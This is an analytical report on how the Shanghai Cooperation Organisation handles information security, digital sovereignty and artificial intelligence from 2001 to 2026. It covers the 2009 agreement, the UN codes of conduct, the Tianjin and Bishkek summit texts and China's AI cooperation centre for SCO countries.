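# The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation on artificial intelligence and digital sovereignty

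## Information security agreements and early AI texts, 2001 to 2024

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is an intergovernmental body of ten Eurasian states, of which China and Russia are the most influential. It deals mainly with security, and increasingly with trade and technology. Since 2009 its members have defended each state's right to control information and the internet within its own borders. Since 2025 their summits have also produced texts on artificial intelligence (AI). How binding any of these texts are depends on how the organisation makes decisions.

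The Dushanbe Declaration (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2021) traces the SCO to two agreements, from 1996 and 1997, in which China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Tajikistan promised to build military confidence and cut troops along their borders. These five countries and Uzbekistan founded the SCO on 15 June 2001. India and Pakistan joined in June 2017, Iran in July 2023 and Belarus in July 2024. As the Pakistan-based IPD points out, every new member has come from outside the original Central Asian core, which has made unanimous agreement much harder.

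The *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, which the founders signed in June 2002, makes the Council of Heads of State the highest body. The council meets once a year and adopts decisions without a vote, as long as no member objects. A member with doubts about one point can record its opinion without blocking the rest, and a member with no interest in a project can stay out and join later.

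Enforcement is weak. Members carry out SCO decisions through their own national legal procedures, and they settle disputes over the Charter by consultation and negotiation, with no court to rule on them. The heads of state can suspend or expel a member that systematically fails to meet its obligations, but only if every other member agrees, so any one of them can block the penalty.

### How to read an SCO declaration

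In an SCO declaration, the verb is usually the best guide to how much support a proposal had. "Adopted" is the strongest common verb and means that the members agreed on a finished document. "Welcomed" expresses approval, usually of something that one member or an outside body has done or proposed, without a promise to take part. "Noted" records little more than that a proposal exists. In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024), the members adopted a statement on safe drinking water, welcomed a Chinese proposal for a digital education association, and noted an Iranian initiative to consider an SCO police force. This scale is a habit of diplomatic drafting, not a rule in the Charter, and the drafters don't follow it strictly. In the same declaration, for example, the members "noted the adoption" of their own tourism plan.

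The grammatical subject of a sentence also indicates whether every member joined the statement. Most sentences begin with "The Member States", but some list countries instead because at least one member stayed out. At Astana, eight named states reaffirmed their support for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. China had no need to endorse its own programme, so India was the only other member missing from the list. India was also missing from the equivalent list in the Bishkek Declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2019). Only "the interested sides" adopted the SCO's economic development strategy to 2030, a wording that also indicates that some members stayed out but does not name any country.

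### The 2009 agreement on information security

The SCO took up information security early. In a June 2006 statement, its heads of state said that national security directly depended on the global information environment (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2006). They agreed a plan of action the next year, and the members signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* in Yekaterinburg on 16 June 2009.

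The ideas in the SCO's information security treaty were older and largely Russian. In *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, McKune (2015) traced them to 1999, when Russia sent the UN a set of principles of "international information security" and a list of threats to it. She linked this thinking to the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency in the 1990s. The principles made little progress at the UN, but Chinese interest helped turn them into a treaty within the SCO.

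The agreement's definitions are broad. Information security is a condition in which individuals, society and the state are safe from "destructive and other negative impacts in the information space". That space includes cables and servers, as well as every activity with information that affects "individual and social consciousness". An information war can involve damage to computer systems or the psychological manipulation of a population to destabilise the state. Information weapons are the technologies, tools and methods used in such a war, which, read literally, could include a television channel.

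The parties then list six threats, which they spell out in an annex:

| Threat | Examples in the annex |
|---|---|
| Information weapons and information warfare | Attacks that paralyse government, communications or air and missile defence |
| Information terrorism | Online propaganda and recruitment, blocking of media channels |
| Cybercrime | Break-ins, viruses, denial-of-service attacks, fraud |
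| Use of a dominant position in the information space | Monopolies in software and hardware, hidden functions in exported equipment |
| Dissemination of harmful information | Material that distorts the picture of a state's political system, policies or values; promotion of terrorism, separatism and extremism; incitement of ethnic or religious strife |
| Natural and man-made dangers to infrastructure | Disasters that disable networks and public administration |

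Cybersecurity in the narrow sense means protecting computers, networks and data against intrusion, damage and theft. The entries on cybercrime and disasters fit that definition, as does most of the one on warfare. But the entry on harmful information covers damage to a country's political and economic system, or to its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", even when no machine fails and nobody breaks in. The parties name groups and individuals, as well as states, as possible culprits. They do not define when a picture of a government's policies counts as distorted, so presumably that government decides.

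In *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict*, Meyer (2015), a former Canadian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wrote that Western governments tend to think of an open and secure internet without limits on content, while China and Russia see the content itself as a key part of what needs safeguarding.

The parties name sixteen areas of cooperation to be developed later, among them joint monitoring of threats, work against cybercrime, new international law to limit information weapons, and "governance internationalization" of the internet. The firmest duty is in Article 4, which bars each party from misusing or attacking another's information resources or critical structures and requires each to help the others protect theirs. The parties define information resources to include "information itself and its flows", so this duty arguably covers much more than hacking. Each party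 also had to name its responsible authorities within sixty days of the agreement's entry into force, and the parties are to consult, as a rule, every six months.

The agreement lets any party withhold information if disclosure might harm its national interests, and leave on ninety days' notice. Each party pays its own meeting costs, and the parties are to resolve disputes through consultation and negotiation.

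The agreement is nonetheless a treaty in law, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's record of the agreement (2009) lists it as in force. The record gives the date of signature as the date of entry into force, but under Article 12 the agreement took effect thirty days after a fourth state had completed its internal procedures. The Charter requires new members to comply with SCO treaties, but they do not automatically become parties to this agreement, which has its own accession procedure.

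### The codes of conduct of 2011 and 2015

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan took these ideas back to the UN, submitting an "international code of conduct for information security" drafted as a possible General Assembly resolution. The code is annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (2011). It was voluntary and open to all states.

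It repeats much of the 2009 agreement. Subscribing states would cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". They would try to stop other states from using technological advantages to weaken a country's independent control of its systems. They would respect the freedom to seek and spread information "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations".

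Meyer thought a political code was a clever choice of form because it is easier to accept than a treaty, particularly for American administrations, which have become reluctant to put agreements before the Senate. He found the content troublesome because the sponsors left important terms undefined. He suggested that the ban on "hostile activities" could cover hosting a server for an opposition group's website. Grigsby's *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (2015) reports that many Western governments dismissed the code as an attempt to justify more state control over online content and the running of the internet. Just Security's *International Cyber Governance* adds that the United States and others rejected it because it seemed to deny that existing law applied.

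Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then joined as sponsors, and the six states sent a revised code in January 2015, annexed to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015 from the Permanent Representatives* (2015). The revision narrowed the duty to suppress information. In 2011 states were to help one another suppress information that undermined a country's stability, but the 2015 duty covers only terrorism, separatism, extremism and incitement to ethnic, racial or religious hatred. Political stability moved to a separate clause, in which states promise not to use technology themselves to interfere in each other's affairs, a much less intrusive commitment than helping to silence critics. The revision also dropped the phrase about the spiritual and cultural environment. Grigsby read the changes as mostly a matter of style, which understates the narrowing of the duty to suppress.

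The sponsors also changed the clause on free expression, replacing the reference to national laws with one to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such freedoms. They included the article's conditions that restrictions must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. McKune objected that they dwelt on the restrictions and left out privacy altogether, at a time when the disclosures of Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, had put privacy high on the UN's agenda. She also argued that the controls already in place in the sponsoring countries would fail the UN Human Rights Committee's standard that a restriction must not put the right itself in jeopardy.

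The revised code made little progress in the UN's expert process. A few weeks after its submission, Grigsby described it as food for thought in the form of a letter. Later that year, a UN group of government experts "noted" the proposal, a weak form of acknowledgement in UN texts.

### Information security, cyber sovereignty and the charge of censorship

Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state has the right to govern the internet, data and digital technology within its borders. Russia and China both hold this view, though their approaches differ. SCO texts usually refer to the internet or networks.

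The Russian idea of information security starts from the threat of what a foreign power could do with information, and it is typically expressed in military terms such as weapons, warfare and domination. McKune quoted Russian lawmakers who described the internet as able to "encroach on internal sovereign interests and destroy national security". China's "cyber sovereignty" is based on jurisdiction. She also quoted the Chinese government's definition, under which states have authority over the infrastructure and activities on their territory, governments make internet policy to suit national conditions, and no country uses the internet to interfere in another's affairs.

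The Russian and Chinese versions overlap in practice. A government that treats foreign information as a threat needs authority over the networks that carry it, and that authority lets it decide what counts as a threat. The 2009 agreement is closer to the Russian version. The Chinese version is clearer in the Astana Declaration, where the members claimed that each state has a "sovereign right" to govern the internet "within its national segment". The declarations of 2025 and 2026 repeat this clause.

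Critics object that this gives governments a licence to censor. The Internet Governance Project's *Russia China propose UN General Assembly resolution on information security* (2011) interpreted the first code as a way to protect national sovereignty over information and communication. McKune went further. She thought the sponsors wanted to change how states understand human rights law, so that controls on content would look like an accepted application of it. If enough governments supported the code or said nothing, its sponsors could present it as a consensus.

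The 2009 agreement more or less licenses censorship, though it obliges no party to block a website or prosecute a journalist, and in Article 4 the parties affirm respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms. Governments that censor were already doing so, but under the treaty their neighbours accept that harmful content is a security problem and undertake not to interfere.

Russia, China and many developing countries have argued that the existing arrangements for running the internet, in which governments share decisions with companies, technical bodies and civil society, favour the West. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, and many of the largest technology firms are American. The sponsors of the 2015 code therefore wanted all governments to have an equal role in running the internet. The entry on dominance in the 2009 agreement contains a similar complaint about dependence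 on foreign suppliers and secret functions in their equipment. McKune, a critic of the code, acknowledged that the Snowden disclosures had given such accusations credibility.

This is a serious argument, but a state can have good reason to fear hidden functions in imported equipment, or to want a bigger say in how the internet is run, without treating criticism of its policies as a security threat. The members chose to keep the entries on both dominance and harmful information in the 2009 agreement, although the first could stand without the second.

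### From the digital economy to AI

The SCO took up AI mainly through its economic and scientific work. Its leaders did not mention AI in the Bishkek Declaration of 2019, but they called "innovation and the digital economy" a "key factor for medium- and long-term economic growth" and referred to a newly adopted concept for cooperation on digitalisation. In a separate passage on security, they promised to counter the use of information technology to undermine "political, economic and public security".

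On 7 November 2020, SCO secretary-general Vladimir Norov met the founder of the Chinese AI company Xiao-i to discuss the use of AI, big data and 5G networks in SCO countries (Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2020). Three days later the leaders met by video, and Xi Jinping urged them to cooperate on AI and the digital economy (Xi, 2020, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at 20th meeting of SCO Council*). The leaders issued six statements alongside their main declaration. Sun, in *Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists international information security and the digital economy as separate items.

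The digital economy statement was an Uzbek initiative, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Shavkat Mirziyoyev takes part in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization summit* (2020). In the passages quoted in CGTN's *SCO nations to speed up digital economy to fend off pandemic impact* (2020), the leaders linked "digital transformation" to inclusive growth and made a mild offer, saying they were "willing" to exchange experience and best practices under UN leadership. A year later, the prime ministers named the digital economy among their priorities in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's *Joint Communique following the 20th Meeting of the Council* (2021).

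The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's first detailed plan for AI was the *Programme of Cooperation between Authorised Bodies of the Member States on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, dated Samarkand, 16 September 2022. The Secretariat has posted it in Russian. The prime ministers later dated it to September 2023, evidently by mistake. The programme is an arrangement between ministries, mostly those for science and education, and has signature blocks for all eight members of the time, including India. The ministries present it as a way of carrying out the 2020 summit documents, including the statement on the digital economy.

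Their aim is to cooperate in research, development and wide use of AI, for the sake of living standards and economic growth but also of national security and law enforcement. They list eleven kinds of cooperation:

- exchange of experience in developing and applying AI
- joint research, including work on algorithms and mathematical methods
- joint start-ups and accelerator programmes
- investment in AI research
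- training of specialists
- partnerships between government and business
- joint production of software, technology and services by interested parties
- technology for collecting, processing and storing data on online platforms, to train and test AI
- better access to hardware and better data
- exchange of experience on legal and ethical rules for dealings between people and AI
- forums, contests and olympiads for students

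The programme has more substance than most SCO texts on technology. Its items on hardware and data, for instance, name things that the poorer members lack. But the ministries committed no money to it, and each joint project needs its own agreement between the parties that want it. A standing working group on science and technology was to write a "road map" with specific measures. The programme operates only "in accordance with" that road map, so without one the eleven items remain possibilities. The parties are again to settle disagreements through consultation.

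The programme is also about growth. Safety or security (the Russian word covers both) appears once among the principles of cooperation, next to equality and mutual respect, and the stated purpose of exchanging experience on ethical rules is to encourage the development and use of AI. The ministries list no risks. They also left out the earlier language about harmful content, although a government concerned about information that distorts its policies might have been expected to be concerned about AI that can generate such information.

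In July 2023, at the end of India's year as chair, the heads of state called digital transformation a "driver of global, inclusive and sustainable growth" in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's *Statement of the Council of SCO Heads of State* on the subject. That October, in the organisation's *Joint communique following the 22nd meeting of the Heads of Government* (2023), the prime ministers stressed the importance of carrying out the AI programme and praised a plan for a "New Economic Dialogue" on AI, robotics, biotechnology and other "industries of the future".

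By the Astana summit of July 2024, the vocabulary had changed. The leaders still attached "great importance to the development and application of artificial intelligence technologies", but they now added their readiness to work together against "the associated risks" and to improve the "safety, accountability, reliability, trust and fairness" of AI. These are stock terms of international AI policy and quite different from the language used at Yekaterinburg. The leaders did not name a single risk or assign any SCO body to deal with one. The AI paragraph comes directly after one on joint scientific research, while the sovereign right to govern the internet appears much earlier in the declaration, next to cybercrime.

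## The AI texts of the Tianjin and Bishkek summits

SCO leaders gave AI a single paragraph at the Astana summit in 2024. At the Tianjin summit on 1 September 2025, they gave it several paragraphs in their general declaration, and nine of the ten leaders also issued a separate statement on it. At the Bishkek summit on 1 September 2026, they wrote much less about AI but moved it from the passages on science to those on security.

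### AI in the Tianjin Declaration

All ten leaders, including India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Tianjin Declaration. The main passage on AI is in its fourth part, between the passages on science and tourism.

The members start from a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data or computing power to develop and use AI. They stress that all countries have equal rights to do so. This is easy to agree to because it doesn't oblige anyone to supply what other countries lack, such as advanced chips. Elsewhere in the declaration the members oppose "unilateral coercive measures" in trade, so the statement about equal rights is probably also a complaint about export controls, though they mention neither chips nor any exporting country.

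The members then noted their readiness to work together to prevent risks, so as to keep improving seven qualities of AI: safety, accountability, reliability, transparency, inclusiveness, trustworthiness and fairness. Transparency and inclusiveness were new since Astana. The members did not define any of the seven or say how to measure them.

The most practical item is a road map for the 2022 AI programme, which had gone without one for almost three years. The road map is dated Chengdu, 12 June 2025. *SCO ministers reaffirm sci-tech cooperation in Chengdu* (China Daily, 2025) reports that the members' science ministers met there that day. They presumably approved the road map at that meeting, but the article does not describe it. At Tianjin, the leaders called for the road map to be implemented but set no deadline.

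Several other ideas were only "noted", including a mechanism for cooperation on AI, another for advanced and breakthrough technologies, and a programme called "SCO Technologies of the Future". In an SCO communiqué from Moscow that November, the prime ministers repeated the call to carry out the road map and noted proposals for an AI expert meeting in 2026, a high-level conference in Kazakhstan in 2027 and a committee on new technologies. The members were still collecting suggestions for AI bodies and had not agreed to create one.

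The declaration covers the internet and information security in its second part, on security, without connecting them with AI. The members oppose the militarisation of information technology and repeat that each state has a sovereign right to govern the internet within its national segment. They want the UN to develop universal rules on information security, on a voluntary basis, and call for efforts towards signing the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

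### Accountability and controllability

Russian and Chinese were the SCO's official languages in 2025, and the two versions of the declaration differ on AI. The Russian list of qualities includes "accountability", while the SCO's Chinese text has *kekongxing*, "controllability", in its place. The English rendering in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* also has "controllability", evidently because it follows the Chinese.

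Accountability and controllability are different demands. An AI system is accountable if a person or company has to answer for what it does, and controllable if somebody can direct it or switch it off. A system might meet only one of these demands, as when a company has to answer for a system it can't control, or a government controls a system but answers to nobody. The Chinese word for "controllable" leaves open whether the user, the developer or the state should have control.

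The Chinese text is a little firmer too. It says the members "will" uphold people-centred AI and guard against risks together, while in the Russian text they only note their readiness to work on the risks. The versions also differ on a proposed AI centre in Dushanbe. In the Russian text, the members welcome a UN resolution that notes the proposal, but in the Chinese text they note the proposal themselves. The Chinese text also uses the short phrase "network sovereignty" where the Russian has a formula about a national segment of the internet.

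Such differences hardly matter while nobody has to apply the list, but they would if the members tried to turn it into common rules. Nine members raised that possibility on the same day. There will soon be an official English version to compare as well, since the leaders signed a protocol at Bishkek that gives English official status, according to BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026).

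### The Tianjin AI statement

In the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Russian text, the statement on AI cooperation is issued in the name of the Council of Heads of State, but its opening lists only nine countries, without India. The Tianjin Declaration records the adoption of seven other statements, on subjects from drugs to green industry, but omits this one, presumably because India had to agree to the declaration.

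The nine say that they "intend" to take seven actions:

| Subject | Intended action | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Support its central role in decisions on AI; welcome its resolutions on capacity building and on AI in Central Asia | National priorities and domestic rules |
| Members' initiatives | Welcome a capacity-building plan, a "group of friends" of countries working on the same subject, and the AI Journey conference | None |
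| Infrastructure | Cooperate on AI infrastructure, link projects, promote joint work on applications | Voluntary participation |
| Training | Train specialists, expand university links, share research results and teaching resources | None |
| Investment | Use the SCO Interbank Consortium, an association of the members' banks; support AI projects with resources | Voluntary participation |
| Rules and standards | Develop a dialogue; coordinate development strategies, regulations and technical standards | Respect for state sovereignty |
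| Global governance | Promote mutually beneficial ideas; balance development and security in international regulation | None |

The nine wrote "voluntary" into the clauses that could cost the most money, but it is unclear how much the term covers. In Russian it comes at the end of the infrastructure clause and could apply to all of it, whereas Geopolitechs attaches it only to AI applications. This makes little difference in practice, because the nine do not promise a sum, a site or a date under any of the seven headings, so a member can decline a project without breaking a promise.

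The clause on rules and standards could be the most important. Technical standards determine which systems work together, and a country that adopts its neighbour's standards often finds its neighbour's products the easiest to buy. China has by far the largest AI industry of the nine, so coordination would probably mean moving towards Chinese standards. Any government that dislikes this can cite the reference to sovereignty as a reason to refuse.

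The nine say little about risk. In the preamble they mention "potential risks and challenges" alongside the hope of larger "dividends" from AI, but they do not name any specific risks. Later they promise to promote safe and responsible development and to create trusted AI systems, without saying who would decide whether a system deserves trust.

The statement later gained some support from the whole organisation. In the Moscow communiqué, the heads of all ten delegations, including the foreign minister of India, which had not co-authored the statement, stressed the importance of continuing multilateral work based on it.

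### The digital economy and science statements

The leaders' Tianjin statement on the digital economy has no list of countries, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's Russian text of it does not mention AI. In that text, the leaders say they intend to hold regular policy talks and consider a standing mechanism for them. They also plan to cooperate on digital infrastructure, public services, smart cities and communications networks, and to exchange experience on data privacy standards. They want international rules on data security to take account of national interests, and they reaffirm their intention to ensure information security under their own laws.

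The nine states' statement on science and innovation, in the SCO's Chinese text, commits them to promoting AI research projects, joint laboratories and conferences, and to setting up demonstration projects in fields such as agriculture, energy, education and health care. Participation is voluntary throughout. Even so, a demonstration project in a named field is easier to check than most of what is in their AI statement.

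### AI beside internet sovereignty at Bishkek

The Bishkek Declaration of 1 September 2026 has only two sentences on AI. In the Chinese text from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the members say that AI must be used safely and responsibly. They consider it impermissible to misuse AI to deliberately harm human life and health, or to damage the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. "To this end", they stress the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding on AI.

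The members left out the equal right to develop AI, the seven qualities, capacity building and the Chengdu road map. The passages on science and education, which covered AI a year earlier, no longer mention it. AI now appears in the first part, on world politics and international security. It comes after weapons in space, missile defence, information security, network sovereignty, satellite internet, cybercrime and online extremism, and before nuclear non-proliferation.

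The omission is easy to overinterpret, because the Bishkek Declaration is shorter than the Tianjin one and leaves out many other projects too. The members were still interested in AI as a source of growth. When the prime ministers met in Dushanbe on 20 October, they called for data centres, high-performance computing and infrastructure for developing and using AI, in a communiqué from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. They also stressed equal access to AI for all members, subject to national interests and the peaceful use of science, according to Xinhua's *SCO urges efforts to narrow digital divide among member states* (2026). "Access" goes slightly further than the Tianjin right to develop and use AI, because somebody has to supply the technology, though the prime ministers did not say who would.

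Still, the heads of state discussed AI in their anniversary declaration in terms of security. Their clause on misuse is also very broad. A government that shares the 2009 agreement's view of harmful information could apply "sovereignty" and "security" to a faked video of its president, and perhaps to AI-written criticism of him. The clause is much narrower on harm to people, since it covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents and systems that hurt people without anyone intending it. A government can also always argue that its own military use of AI is not misuse, even though the clause, read literally, might seem to rule out AI in weapons.

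The sentence on satellite internet was also new. The members consider that anyone who provides such a service on their territory without a licence or official approval violates international telecommunications law. They have reason to worry, because a satellite dish can connect its owner to the internet without a national operator, so the government can't filter or cut the connection by giving orders to operators. The members name no company and cite no specific rule, and their shared opinion does not bind other countries. But they call a specific practice illegal, which they never do in their statements on AI.

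### The memorandum, the data centres and the information security plan

The member states signed the AI memorandum at the summit, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, did not list the signatories, and the SCO does not seem to have published the text. Governments generally use a memorandum of understanding to record intentions without taking on legal duties, though the title alone doesn't determine whether this one is binding. The leaders presented the memorandum as a means to safe and responsible use of AI, so it may address misuse, but it could equally be another list of areas for cooperation.

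Slightly more is known about the plan for data centres. According to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum open* (2026), the heads of the members' digital ministries and agencies met in Bishkek on 27 April 2026 and approved a "concept" for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry. They agreed that modern infrastructure for storing and processing data was critical to "technological sovereignty". The official report did not specify which members attended, as SESEC, a European project on standards in China, pointed out in *Shanghai Cooperation Organization Advance Digital Infrastructure and AI Cooperation in Kyrgyzstan* (2026).

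CADE counts the concept among the 28 documents that the leaders adopted at the summit, while BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, describes it as "agreed upon". The leaders did not mention the concept in their declaration. None of these accounts gives a location, capacity, cost or owner for any data centre.

Ownership of a regional centre may prove awkward. The centre could give the smaller members computing power they could not afford alone, but at least some of them would have to keep data on another country's territory and under its laws. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that each state should govern its own digital space.

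"Technological sovereignty" was by then a common phrase in SCO texts. In a July 2026 statement (SCO, 2026), the foreign ministers called for a digital environment based on respect for it. The prime ministers said in October that they wanted to strengthen it, although in the Russian wording of their Shanghai Cooperation Organisation communiqué the phrase appears in a sentence about energy. The phrase turns the members' 2009 complaint about foreign dominance into the aim of having their own infrastructure.

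The leaders also approved a plan for cooperation on international information security from 2026 to 2028. Both CADE and Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit* (2026) list it, but neither describes any measures in it.

The SCO is also creating an institution for information security, but has announced nothing comparable for AI. At Tianjin the members signed an agreement on a Universal Centre for countering security threats, and at Bishkek they approved its regulations, which provide for an information security centre within it. The leaders described the centre's practical work as still to come, but it is to be a permanent SCO body based on a treaty.

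### What the members left out

In the Tianjin and Bishkek declarations, the members did not ask for a binding agreement on AI or accept any duty on AI specific enough for another member to check. At Tianjin they did call for a legally binding agreement to prevent an arms race in space, and for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective way to verify compliance. They repeated the request on space at Bishkek.

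Neither declaration discusses the most advanced AI models as a separate subject, and nor does the AI statement. The leaders did not propose testing models for dangerous abilities before release, reporting serious accidents to one another, or limiting what developers may build. The closest they came to addressing the worry that people might lose control of an AI system was the word "controllability" in the Chinese version of the Tianjin list, and they dropped the list a year later.

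One likely reason for the omission is that most members do not build such models and are more concerned about getting access to them. This is only a partial explanation, because countries that import AI also need to know how it performed in tests and what has gone wrong elsewhere, and an agreement to share that information would have cost far less than a data centre.

### Pakistan's plans as chair

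Pakistan took over the chair at Bishkek and will host the next summit in 2027. According to CADE, it named AI and information technology among its priorities and proposed a "sovereign AI infrastructure and governance ..." focused on responsible and inclusive development. "Sovereign" could mean separate systems under each government's control, or a shared system that makes members less dependent on outside suppliers. The data centre concept suggests a shared system, while the language on network sovereignty suggests separate ones. Pakistan can press for its framework as chair, but it still needs India's consent.

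## China's AI cooperation centre for SCO countries

In November 2025 the SCO's members were still collecting suggestions for a joint AI body, although China had already offered to build one. China's new centre had a director by June 2026. It is the closest thing the SCO countries have to a permanent AI institution, but neither China nor the SCO has published much about it.

### From the Tianjin forum to the Bishkek summit

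China presented the idea for the centre at an AI cooperation forum for SCO countries in Tianjin on 29 May 2025. It released a "construction plan" and invited the other members to help build the centre, according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *China-SCO Construction Plan for the AI Application Cooperation Centre* (2025), an entry in a database of government measures, classes the plan as an agreement between two or more parties but lists only China as implementing it, so the plan seems better described as an invitation.

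Xi Jinping repeated the offer on 1 September 2025 at the "SCO Plus" meeting, which also included leaders from outside the organisation. He said China was "ready to build with all sides" an AI application cooperation centre (Xi, 2025, *Full text of Xi Jinping's speech at the 'Shanghai Cooperation Organization Plus'*). He was firmer about six other bodies, saying China "will establish" platforms for energy, green industry and the digital economy, and "will set up" centres for scientific innovation, higher education and vocational education.

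On 2 June 2026 the AI centre's director, Pan Jingyu, visited SCO secretary-general Nurlan Yermekbayev in Beijing. Pan described the centre's goals, priorities and technical capabilities, but the SCO's report (2026) gives no details. Pan traced the centre to Xi's September speech, although the construction plan came three months before the speech.

Xi's next two announcements made it less clear how many centres there are. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he promised "international AI application cooperation centres" for six groups of countries, including the SCO and BRICS (large emerging economies such as China, Russia and India). In Bishkek on 1 September, he said China would "develop" such a centre with SCO countries (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at 26th Meeting*). *President Xi outlines four-point proposal at SCO Bishkek summit*, an English summary by the Bangladeshi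 news agency UNB, says China "will also establish" one, which sounds like a second centre.

The Bishkek announcement most likely concerns the centre that Pan already ran, under a slightly grander name, though neither China nor the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) seems to have confirmed this. In the Chinese text of his speech to the SCO, Xi used *jianshe* ("build" or "develop") for the AI centre, a verb that also suits work on something that already exists. He used *chengli* ("found") for two centres that were plainly new, on port trade and basic education. The phrase about the AI centre also closely follows the July pledge, as reported in China News Service's *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026). That pledge covered BRICS, for which China already had an AI centre, so Xi was probably not counting only new institutions.

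### What the plan offers

Xinhua's summary of the plan gives three goals: training, industrial cooperation and open-source services. Open-source AI models are ones that developers publish for others to download, run and adapt. GMT8 Press' *China welcomes willing member countries of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2025) has more detail, but it is a short news digest in rough English, so its exact terms may be unreliable. It lists these activities:

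- building shared datasets and corpora (large collections of text for training language models), with an "orderly" flow of data across borders
- sharing data and models, developing "sovereign large models" and recognising one another's standards
- a "green channel" to connect suppliers and buyers of AI
- training courses, staff exchanges and study tours

"Sovereign large models" probably means language models that a country can run under its own control and in its own languages. They could be the most valuable item for the smaller members, because companies have little commercial reason to build a good model for Kyrgyz or Tajik. But such a model needs a lot of text in the language, and a government that wants Chinese help may have to let that text leave the country. "Orderly" presumably leaves each government to decide how much to share.

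Mutual recognition of standards usually means that a product tested in one country can be sold in another without a second test. China would probably benefit most from this, as it would from the standards clause in the Tianjin AI statement.

Neither summary mentions computing power, though the poorer members can't train large models without it. The listed goals also leave out safety, but China raised it separately at the forum. *China-SCO AI forum charts path toward inclusive digital development* (He, 2025), a report for the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, describes a four-point Chinese proposal on policy coordination, technology, applications and AI security governance.

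### The farm navigation system

Companies showed their products at the forum, including an automatic steering system for farm machinery made by the Tianjin company Nongxin. A farmer sets a route in advance, and the system tracks the machine's position and keeps it on course. It can follow straight, curved and circular paths and make U-turns by itself, according to a 2025 report in China Daily. That May, a Nongxin technician was in Ussuriysk, in Russia's Far East, teaching farmers to use it.

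Xinhua's *China, SCO countries expand cooperation in AI applications* (2025) quotes an engineer at the company as saying it had sold "dozens" of the systems to Russia. It also reports that a distributor in Kazakhstan bought 40 pool-cleaning robots.

These were ordinary sales by private companies before the centre existed, so they do not count as its work. The products were finished and had a narrow use, and buying them does not teach the buyer how to build them.

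### Who runs the centre, who pays and where it is

The centre is a Chinese body that works with SCO countries. Yermekbayev praised "the decision of the Chinese side" to create it and said the SCO Secretariat was ready to establish ties with it, which suggests that the centre is not part of the SCO. The SCO's Universal Centre for countering security threats, by contrast, is based on a treaty among the members.

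This arrangement lets China start work without waiting for ten governments to agree. It also leaves the other members with no formal say in the centre's priorities, unless China gives them one, and no way to hold China to the plan.

China presumably pays the centre's running costs, but it has not published a budget. At Tianjin, Xi promised 2 billion yuan (about $281 million) in grants to SCO members within the year and 10 billion yuan in loans to the banks of the SCO Interbank Consortium over three years, according to China Daily's *Xi addresses SCO summit meeting in China's Tianjin*. Some of that money could go to AI, but Xi did not link it to the centre.

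The centre's address does not seem to be public either. This is unusual, because China tends to open its centres for SCO countries with a ceremony soon after Xi announces them. China Daily's *China-SCO Sci-Tech Innovation Cooperation Center unveiled in Qingdao* (2025) and Xinhua's *China, SCO members deepen basic education cooperation, with AI in focus* (2026) mention two of the centres below.

| Body | Xi's announcement | Opening | Place |
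|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy platform | 1 September 2025 | 2 September 2025 | Tianjin |
| Science and technology innovation centre | 1 September 2025 | By 5 September 2025 | Qingdao |
| Port economy centre | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Tianjin |
| Basic education centre | 1 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Beijing |
| AI centre | 1 September 2025 | No date published; director in post by 2 June 2026 | Not published |

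In September 2026, Xinhua listed Tianjin's two platforms and two centres for SCO countries. The AI centre was not among them, although Tianjin hosted the forum and would be an obvious location for the centre.

A quick opening is weak evidence of how much a centre will do later. Officials must have prepared the other centres well before Xi announced them, and an opening ceremony is easier to arrange than a training programme.

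### Projects and training places

China does not seem to have published any figures for people trained, projects completed or computing power supplied by the AI centre. Two of Xi's pledges could be mistaken for such figures. At Bishkek, he promised 100 "technological cooperation projects" with other SCO countries over three years. In the Chinese text these are *keji* (science and technology) projects, so they need not involve AI, and he did not assign them to the centre. In Shanghai he had promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, but these are shared among all developing countries, at about 1,000 a year.

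If the centre starts to report results, they may be hard to tell apart from those of similar bodies. The Qingdao centre also has AI among its priorities. *SCO cooperation narrowing regional digital divide* (2026), written by two Chinese researchers for China Daily, discusses a China–SCO laboratory for "digital and intelligent applications" and an alliance of computing power companies, which both opened in Tianjin in 2026. The alliance might supply the computing power that the AI plan seems to lack, but the article does not state how much the alliance has.

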